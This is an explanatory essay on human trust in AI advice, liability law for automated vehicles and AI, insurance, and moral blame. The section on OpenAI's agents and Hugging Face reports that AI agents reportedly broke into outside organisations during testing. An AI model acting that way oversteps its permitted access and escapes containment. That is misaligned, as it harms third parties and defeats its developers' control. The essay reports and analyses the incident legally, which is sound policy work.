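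The evidence for confidence displays is better, although it comes from one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a display with 72 AI-trained physicians, who could all consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

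The trial does not show which part of the display helped. Planted errors are also an easy test for the traffic light, because nothing would cause the other models to make the same ones. Models trained on similar data may make some of the same natural mistakes, just as two sensors can fail together, and the light would then be green when it should be red.

A pause can make people think before they accept an answer. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that people relied less on wrong advice if they had to wait for it, ask for it or decide for themselves first. Participants tended to dislike the versions that worked best, which is a problem for companies that want people to keep using their products. Pauses also don't always prevent overreliance. The physicians using CORA had to give their own answer and rate every source before revising it, and they still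 gave up 17 of 48 correct answers. Tesla's warnings also interrupt drivers, who learned to dismiss them with a nudge.

Training in AI did not stop faulty advice from misleading the Pakistani physicians, though there was no untrained group to show whether they would otherwise have done worse. Expertise in the task seems to help more. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a strong protective effect of seniority in breast imaging, though its sample of trainees was small. Experience takes a long time to gain, however, and junior doctors might not gain it if they rely on AI.

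Another approach is to give the person something to do. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stop steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* favours the first design, based on a survey of owners. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest giving people work they can do well instead of asking them to watch for rare mistakes.

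### Public confidence and the charge of marketing

Public confidence in an AI system is separate from a user's reliance on it. A resident can oppose robotaxis without ever riding in one, and a driver who tells a pollster that automation is dangerous may still check messages while Autopilot steers. Reliance affects what happens in the next few seconds on the road, while public confidence affects whether a city allows the service and whether people choose it.

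People can trust a system too little as well as too much. Judging by Waymo's record on city streets, the public would probably suffer more injuries if it refused robotaxis altogether and relied on human drivers. Crashes are too rare for most people to judge this from their own rides, so they depend on published crash data and on companies being honest about it. A company that withholds facts can quickly lose their trust.

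Some of the work of building trust belongs to marketing rather than safety engineering. Chanda and colleagues refer to research in which citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* criticizes carmakers for sometimes giving partial automation names that imply the car drives itself. Random citations and misleading names raise trust without making the system any more trustworthy, and so make misuse more likely.

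Kasneci and Kasneci state a better aim, "justified trust, not maximal trust". One test of whether a measure supports justified trust is whether it makes people less likely to follow the system when it is wrong. Unlike a flattering name, a traffic light that turns red for a company's own product can pass this test.

Raising trust can still improve safety when disuse is the bigger problem, as it was for the physicians who kept 61 wrong answers. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that doctors were often sceptical of language models because they could not see the evidence behind a diagnosis, which a developer can try to fix. Other doubts are well founded. In one case in that study, a model suggested a large fluid infusion for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, although a weak heart may not cope with the extra fluid. A doctor who rejects that advice has calibrated trust, and the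 developer should improve the model before trying to change the doctor's mind.

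## Liability: the rules that decide who pays

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Better-calibrated trust may make doctors less likely to accept wrong advice from an AI system, but it doesn't compensate a patient who has already been harmed. If nobody has a duty to pay, the patient bears the loss, which Burton and colleagues call the liability gap. In most countries, victims have two main ways to avoid this gap. A negligence claim requires proof that a person or company failed to take reasonable care. A strict product liability claim doesn't require that proof, but it can be made only against manufacturers and other businesses in the supply chain.

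### What the victim has to prove

Suppose the pedestrian on the foggy road sues the car's manufacturer for negligence. She has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. If the factory built the car as the engineers designed it, she has to challenge the design. She must also show that the company should have foreseen the danger when it supplied the car, perhaps by testing more in fog.

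A manufacturer may avoid liability even if it knew about the danger. Burton and colleagues, using English law as their example, explain that taking a known risk can be justified, provided there is genuine demand for the product, the product is as safe as the company can make it at reasonable cost, and the danger is not far out of proportion to the social benefits. Complying with official minimum standards is also generally evidence of reasonable care.

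Strict product liability does not depend on whether anyone was careless. The pedestrian has to prove that the car was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective, roughly, if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so even a carefully tested car can be defective. But a single mistake does not prove a defect, because people may not be entitled to expect a sign reader that never makes one. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Wendehorst, 2022) reserves the term "strict liability" for rules under which a victim has to prove little more than causation, as is often the case with aircraft and railways. Product liability is only partly strict by that standard, because the victim also has to prove a defect.

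AI makes both claims harder to prove. Nobody can read the rules inside a machine-learning model the way a programmer reads ordinary code, so even an expert may be unable to explain why the car misread the sign. The pedestrian needs that explanation in a negligence claim to show what a careful developer would have done differently, and in a product liability claim to show that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the crash. Meanwhile, the company holds the training data and the test results.

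Connected products also have many suppliers. Wendehorst gives the example of a smart watering system that floods its owner's premises. The cause may be the system itself, a humidity sensor that the owner bought separately, or weather data from another provider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert puts the chance that the watering system was at fault at 40%, the sensor at 35% and the weather data at 25%. An English court would normally require the owner to prove that a defendant was more likely than not responsible. The owner would therefore lose against all three companies, although one of them caused the flood.

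Software updates fit poorly with older liability laws, which judge a product as it was when the manufacturer supplied it. Under the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put an earlier EU directive into British law, a manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose later. This rule suits a kettle, which doesn't change after sale, but a car may receive new software every month, and a model that keeps learning may develop dangerous behaviour years after it was sold. Burton and colleagues add that the 1987 Act probably doesn't cover software unless it comes on a physical medium, such as a disc. Negligence law has a similar limit, though a manufacturer may have a duty to recall a product that proves particularly dangerous after sale.

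### Tech neutrality

The law has another gap when a company replaces an employee with a machine. If a courier carelessly knocks someone down on a delivery, the courier's employer must pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised the courier perfectly. This rule, called vicarious liability, applies only if the employee committed a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence), and a machine cannot commit one because it is not a legal person. If a delivery robot makes the same mistake, the victim has to show that the company itself was careless, and a company that followed the manufacturer's guidance will rarely have been careless.

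Suppose a firm's couriers carelessly injure 10 people a year and each claim costs £20,000, so the firm pays £200,000 a year. It then switches to robots that injure 12 people a year, but the firm's poor maintenance causes only one of those injuries. The firm now pays £20,000 a year, although its deliveries injure two more people. The other 11 victims have to claim against the manufacturer and may not succeed.

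Burton and colleagues argue that tort law should be "tech neutral", meaning that it should neither encourage nor discourage a new technology that poses the same risk to other people as the old one. They propose that Parliament create a statutory form of vicarious liability, under which a court would treat a machine as a person only to make its user pay. The machine could not own property or sue anyone. They think tougher rules for manufacturers would not be enough, because the user would still escape liability by replacing staff with machines. They also warn against giving victims claims that they would not have against a human worker, since this could discourage the use of machines that are safer than people.

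The same problem affects systems that only give advice. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation is not negligent if a reasonable doctor would have relied on it, so the patient has no negligence claim against the doctor or the hospital. This is true even if a human colleague who gave the same advice would have been negligent. The gap is smaller than with a robot, because a doctor who relies on the system unreasonably is still liable.

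The proposal works best when a machine does a job that a human used to do. A court can ask whether a careful courier would have seen the pedestrian. It is much harder to say what a careful employee would have done in place of software that reads a million customer files overnight. Machines also make mistakes that no person would make, such as taking a pedestrian for a road sign. Their owners would have to pay for these mistakes even if the machines had a better record than people overall. This seems fair, because an employer also pays when an otherwise excellent driver is careless once.

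### Britain's two Acts on automated vehicles

Britain has closed most of the gap for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect or carelessness. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Burton and colleagues call this an ad hoc solution because it relies on compulsory motor insurance and doesn't cover people injured by other autonomous systems.

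Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car legally counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it and a company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, has taken responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Prosecutors cannot charge that person with speeding or careless driving that happens while the car is driving itself. The user-in-charge must still keep the car insured and take over when the car gives enough warning. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.

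The company can face fines or lose its authorisation if the car drives badly, and it commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information. The government's safety principles must aim for these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is more demanding than the average-driver test many in the industry prefer.

The Act became law in May 2024, but the authorisation scheme needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026. On that timetable, drivers do not yet have the new immunity as of December 2026.

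Partial automation that requires constant supervision, such as Tesla's Autopilot, does not count as self-driving under the Act, so the driver remains responsible for the driving. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to mislead people into thinking it can drive itself.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A US jury has had to divide blame between a driver and the maker of his partly automated car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured Angulo,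 her boyfriend, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million: $59 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $70 million for Angulo. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share, so Tesla owed $19.5 million to the estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the victims.

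Florida courts have two tests for a defective product. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The plaintiffs said the Model S lacked three features, and business groups supporting Tesla disputed all three in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026).

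| Missing feature | What it might have done | Business groups' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which limits where Autopilot works | Kept Autopilot off on that road | Not standard in 2019, and buyers did not expect it |
| A camera that watches the driver | Detected that McGee had stopped watching the road | Not standard in 2019, and buyers did not expect it |
| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | Stopped the car before it hit the SUV | Could brake for imaginary hazards and cause rear-end collisions |

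Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the company made the product. The brief argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. It also argues that Tesla had no duty to warn drivers about the obvious danger of looking for a phone at 62 mph.

The objection to the first two features is weakened by an earlier product. Cadillac's Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system sold since 2017, had a camera facing the driver and worked only on mapped highways. These features were rare in 2019, but the risk-utility test depends on whether a reasonable alternative existed, not on whether most companies had adopted it. The argument about causation is harder to answer, because McGee could have dropped his phone in an ordinary car with his foot on the accelerator, and nobody would have blamed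 the manufacturer.

The plaintiffs' case therefore depended partly on McGee's trust in Autopilot. If he looked away because he believed it would cope, then Tesla's design and advertising contributed to the crash. Jurors heard public claims about Autopilot by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. Tesla later argued that it was unfair for them to hear these claims, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's attempt to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla had earlier turned down a chance to settle for $60 million.

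Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court in July 2026 to throw out the judgment. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would be about $128 million, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. However, the $200 million in punitive damages is only about 1.6 times the victims' whole loss of $129 million, so it would already be within a limit based on that figure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

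### The EU's new product liability rules

A European court could divide the damages for such a crash quite differently. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces the EU's 1985 rules for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to products that reached the market earlier. (The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the start as "after 9 December", but a later correction brought it forward by a day.)

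Under the new rules, a manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim full compensation even if a third party helped cause the damage. On the Florida jury's figures, a carmaker in Tesla's position would owe the two victims the whole $129 million, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. The actual sum would probably be much lower, because European courts tend to award less and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

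The directive now treats software as a product, whether it runs in a car or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book. Courts may have to decide whether bad medical advice from a chatbot is information or the output of a defective product. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

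A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use, including mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. A company cannot make a dangerous product safe just by warning people about it. The rules on foreseeable use and warnings would have made it harder for Tesla to put all the blame on McGee.

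Weak security can also make a product defective, as when a flaw in a car's software lets a stranger disable the brakes. If someone exploits the flaw and causes a crash, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker. But it may owe less, or nothing, to a victim who carelessly failed to install a security update.

The directive also makes manufacturers liable for some defects that appear after the sale. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. During that time, it cannot escape liability by proving that a defect appeared after the sale if the cause was its own software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive does not require companies to issue updates, but a company that does not fix a dangerous weakness may have to pay for the injuries that follow.

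Manufacturers are also responsible for components and digital services that they build into their products or approve. If the weather data came as part of the watering system, the system's manufacturer would be responsible for both, and the chance that the fault lay with that company would rise from 40% to 65%. If English courts applied the EU's rule, the owner of the flooded premises could then win under the English standard of proof.

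### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. It can require the company to present that evidence in an understandable form, and it can protect trade secrets. The court also has to presume certain facts unless the company disproves them.

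| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
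| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption should help most with opaque AI systems. The European Parliament and Council say that claimants relying on it don't have to describe an AI system's specific characteristics or show how these make causation harder to prove. The pedestrian in the fog could show that the sign was clean and correctly placed, and that the car passed it without slowing down. If a judge found that a defect was the likely cause and that fuller proof was excessively difficult, the company would have to show that something else caused the harm.

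How often this happens will depend on what judges consider excessive. Finland and Sweden have drafted less demanding wording, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith. That may conflict with the directive, which generally forbids countries to be stricter or more lenient than its own rules.

Companies can also still escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect while the product was under their control. A developer might use this defence for a rare failure in a model that nobody fully understands. According to the directive's preamble, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Courts will have to reconcile the two, and the answer may differ between countries. Finland, for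 example, will continue to exclude the defence altogether.

### Missing losses and late laws

The directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim.

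These exclusions cover some of the most serious harms involving AI systems. The Dutch families wrongly accused of benefit fraud suffered mainly financial losses, so most would have struggled to bring a claim under rules like these. As a company, Binance could not have used such rules to recover its stolen cryptocurrency from a software supplier. These victims can still sue under other national laws, including negligence law, but usually without the help of the new presumptions.

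Even victims whom the directive covers may have to wait for their country to put it into national law, because they generally cannot rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company. All 27 member states must change their laws by 9 December 2026. Around August, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

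Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and eastern Europe, adds Slovakia to the countries that have finished, bringing the total to at least four. Germany and the Netherlands had bills in parliament in the summer and may have finished since. Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not finished by late November, less than two weeks before the deadline.

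### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in the summer of 2026. An agent is an AI system that can use software tools and carry out a series of actions by itself. The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, says the agents reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing.

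The new directive would not help Hugging Face recover its costs, because the break-in happened before the rules applied and the directive compensates only individuals. An individual who lost personal files in a similar incident next year would have a better chance, but the developer would not be liable if it had never placed the product on the EU market or put it into service. A company's first use of its own software in the EU can count as putting it into service, so the result might depend on where the developer ran the test.

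Hugging Face could sue for negligence instead and argue that OpenAI failed to contain its agents properly. It would have to show what a reasonably careful developer would have done, but no settled standard exists for containing agents. Its losses would probably be mostly the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and Wendehorst notes that national laws still differ on whether damage to data counts as damage to property.

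Laws against hacking might also apply. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows some victims to sue, but its main provisions apply only if someone gained access intentionally. OpenAI could argue that nobody at the company intended the break-in, and it is not clear that an agent's goals count as anyone's intention in law.

The tech neutrality rule that Burton and colleagues propose would give Hugging Face a simpler argument. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers while carrying out a security test for OpenAI, the company would probably have been vicariously liable. Under this rule, a court could treat the agent's actions the same way, and nobody would have to prove that a manager had been careless.

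The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is another response. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, told Jahangir that the Commission has sent several companies requests for information. But fines do not compensate victims, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It is far from clear whether a laboratory test becomes a real-world test when the agent escapes.

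### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would also have helped companies and people whose losses the product liability rules do not cover, where national law allowed them to sue. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved the defendant was at fault, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that this fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

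The European Parliament debated the issue again on 22 October 2026, and the centrist parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen were divided. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

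Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said much the same at a summit in Dublin the week before. But Uuk lists Axel Voss, a German member of the same group, among the politicians who think the agent incidents have exposed gaps in the law.

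The charger is a poor example for van Sparrentak's case, because the new product liability rules already cover AI software that injures someone at home. Kokalari's answer is weaker, because the AI Act can prevent some harm and punish companies that break its rules but gives victims no general right to compensation. Kokalari could argue instead that lawmakers should see how the new product liability rules work before adding to them. That would be reasonable for injuries, but not for losses those rules exclude.

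Reviving the old directive would not fully solve Hugging Face's problem either. The company would still have to prove that OpenAI had been at fault before a court could presume that the fault caused the break-in. An act like van Sparrentak's could remove that requirement for accidents during testing. After the break-in, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a narrower liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. It might cover the next break-in of this kind, but it would not help a family that an ordinary risk-scoring system had wrongly marked as fraudulent.

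## How liability and blame change behaviour

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so liability rules affect how many people get hurt as well as who receives compensation. Economists have a simple model of this effect on firms. Doctors and safety drivers also respond to the threat of blame, but not always in ways that improve safety.

### The price of a precaution

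In the standard model, a firm spends an amount x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as it spends more. If an accident does harm h and the firm has to pay for all of it, the firm's expected cost is

x + p(x)h

The firm chooses the x that minimises this sum. It keeps adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the average harm it prevents. If the firm pays for all the harm, this choice also minimises the total cost to everyone.

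Suppose a company runs AI agents that manage its customers' records. A review step would cost 3 and cut the chance of a loss of 100 from 10% to 5%, reducing the average loss by 5.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Expected cost without the review | Expected cost with the review | Does it buy the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 3 + 5 = 8 | Yes |
| 60% | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Either way |
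| One third | 3.3 | 3 + 1.7 = 4.7 | No |

A company that bears a third of the loss saves only about 1.7 by spending 3, so it skips a precaution that is well worth taking, and the victims bear most of the extra loss. Tesla also bore a third of the blame in the Florida case, before punitive damages.

Negligence law can produce the same result if courts make the company pay only when it has skipped the review. The company then compares paying 3 for the review with an expected cost of 10 for skipping it. But a judge has to decide whether the review was worth its cost, and engineers have few agreed standards for machine learning to guide that decision. Strict liability leaves the calculation to the company, which usually knows more than the court. It also gives the company a reason to use its agents less for dangerous jobs, because the company pays even for accidents that reasonable care would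 not have prevented.

### Firms that cannot pay, harms nobody traces, and insurance

The model assumes that the company will pay in full. A company with assets of only 40 can lose no more than that in an accident, so the review would save it only 2 and the company wouldn't buy it. A start-up may therefore take less care than a large company under the same law.

Some victims never find out what harmed them. A family that loses a benefit may not know that software was involved. If only half of the accidents lead to a claim, the review saves the company 2.5, again less than the review costs. A court could correct this by doubling the damages in the cases it sees, but it would need to know how many cases never reached it.

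Insurance can remove or preserve a company's incentive to add a review step. If an insurer charges every customer the same premium and pays for all their accidents, the review step saves the company nothing. If the insurer inspects safeguards and cuts the premium from 10 to 5 for customers with a review step, the company saves the full 5. To set premiums this way, an insurer has to know which safeguards work, but it has few past claims involving AI to learn from.

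In 2026 many American insurers were trying to avoid covering AI risks. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes three optional exclusions for generative AI from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It applies to any use or development of AI, and to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

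Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damages from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, and some exclusions took effect as early as January. But an insurer that has permission to use an exclusion doesn't necessarily use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the three standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. He defended them by saying that insurers might otherwise refuse some customers altogether.

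The effect of exclusions on safety depends on which company loses cover. A rich company whose flat-rate policy used to cover all its losses now bears them itself, so the review step is worth 5 to it again. The company with assets of 40 still saves only 2 from the review step, and its victim now recovers 40 instead of 100. Exclusions could therefore make large companies more careful while leaving the victims of small ones worse off.

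CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that many businesses won't do anything they cannot insure, so insurers are in effect regulating AI "by withdrawal" when they could be setting standards for its safe use. Unclear wording in exclusions may add to the problem. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that the head of the insurance broker Marsh wants more nuanced exclusions.

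A few companies are trying to apply the model's recommendation. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million to monitor its clients' AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that can monitor the agents may be able to charge careless clients more. Harbor has yet to show that it can recognise bad decisions before they do damage.

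### When a person deserves blame

After an accident, an engineer or a doctor may lose a job, a licence or a good reputation, no matter who pays the damages. Whether this is fair depends on whether the person deserves blame. In *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) use two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle: the person must have had some control over what happened and must have known what they were doing.

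People can be at fault for failing to find something out, so ignorance is not always an excuse. An engineer who never tested a sign reader in fog can't avoid blame by saying they didn't know how it behaves there. An engineer who tested it thoroughly and still missed a rare failure has a much better excuse.

AI can weaken both conditions. Porter and colleagues give the example of a car that can overtake. Its engineers decide to give it that ability, but they may not understand how it will choose when to pull out. If it also keeps learning after its release, they lose some control over what it can do.

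Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, start from answerability, a milder idea than blame. A person is answerable for an action if others can reasonably ask them to justify it, and a good enough justification clears them. A machine can help cause an accident, but nobody can hold it answerable, so requests for justification have to go to people and organisations.

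Liability and blame often fall on whoever was nearest to the accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, at the expense of an operator who had little control over it.

In 2024, Tom Lawton and colleagues similarly warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI. A doctor can face a claim for accepting a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. Even if the hospital pays the damages, the doctor still has to go through the complaint and the investigation.

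This is unfair, and it is also a safety problem. As the operator absorbs more of the loss, the developer bears less of it and may skip a precaution that the operator has no power to add.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone and that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, and each time it lost the record of her movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

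Ryan and colleagues analyse the crash with two diagrams. The first shows who had which task before the crash. The second marks where each task went wrong, using words such as "late" and "insufficient", and shows who was answerable and who or what was only a cause.

| Who or what | Task | What went wrong | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulator (NHTSA) | Oversee tests of automated vehicles | Weak oversight; safety assessments were voluntary | None |
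| Uber's self-driving division | Assess the risks, develop the system, train and monitor the driver | Poor risk assessment; did not monitor the driver's attention | No prosecution; settled with the family |
| Driving software | Warn of a collision | Late warning | None possible |
| Safety driver | Watch the road and intervene | Distracted; intervened too late | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Pedestrian | Follow the rules of the road | Crossed at night away from a crosswalk | Died in the crash |

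Vasquez could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber had more ways to prevent it. It could have built software that kept a record of Herzberg's path, let the car do more braking on its own, or checked whether its drivers were paying attention. The regulator could have required a proper safety assessment before the test.

In 2019 prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

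The crumple zone describes this outcome only partly, because Vasquez was at fault. Vasquez had been trained to take over and knew that the job was to watch the road, which meets both conditions for blame. But Uber had control too, and it should have known that people who supervise a machine tend to stop watching, because researchers had documented this for decades. Vasquez was still the only person to face punishment.

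One reason is what philosophers call the problem of many hands. When dozens of people contribute to a decision, it is much harder to say who is responsible than when a driver is alone in a car. The accident report named nobody at Uber as responsible for the risk assessment. Staff were also under pressure to deliver, and managers discouraged them from raising safety concerns, so an engineer might have had a partial excuse.

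Uber settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Ryan and colleagues call this a missed opportunity to test who is liable for such accidents, and note that a settlement also spares a company the scrutiny of a trial. Their diagrams don't show how to divide the blame, because they don't measure how much each failure contributed. They are also easier to draw once an accident report exists.

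The diagrams may be more useful before an accident. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) recommend recording everyone's safety tasks during development, so that the nearest operator does not become the only person responsible by default. If Uber had done this honestly, it might have noticed how many of its precautions depended on one driver staying alert.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

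Few malpractice cases involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers ask members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as large. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

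Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German physicians, since German judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
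| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected it and gave the unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected it and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Doctors who rejected standard advice scored lowest in every group, but they had departed from normal practice as well as from the AI's advice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the two effects. In 2020, Americans rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose, whichever dose it was, but only 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose. In 2023, these differences were 0.42 and 0.29 points.

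These results suggest that, contrary to legal scholars' fears, malpractice law wouldn't discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, at least in the United States and Germany. But the benefit of the AI's support fell by about two thirds between the two American studies. Attitudes may have changed, or the samples may have differed. Nearly half the Americans recruited for the second study didn't finish it or failed its attention checks.

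Mock jurors judge doctors more harshly when the AI was right and the doctor was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people considered a case where a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What jurors learned about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
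| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its "normal" results are wrong | One third |
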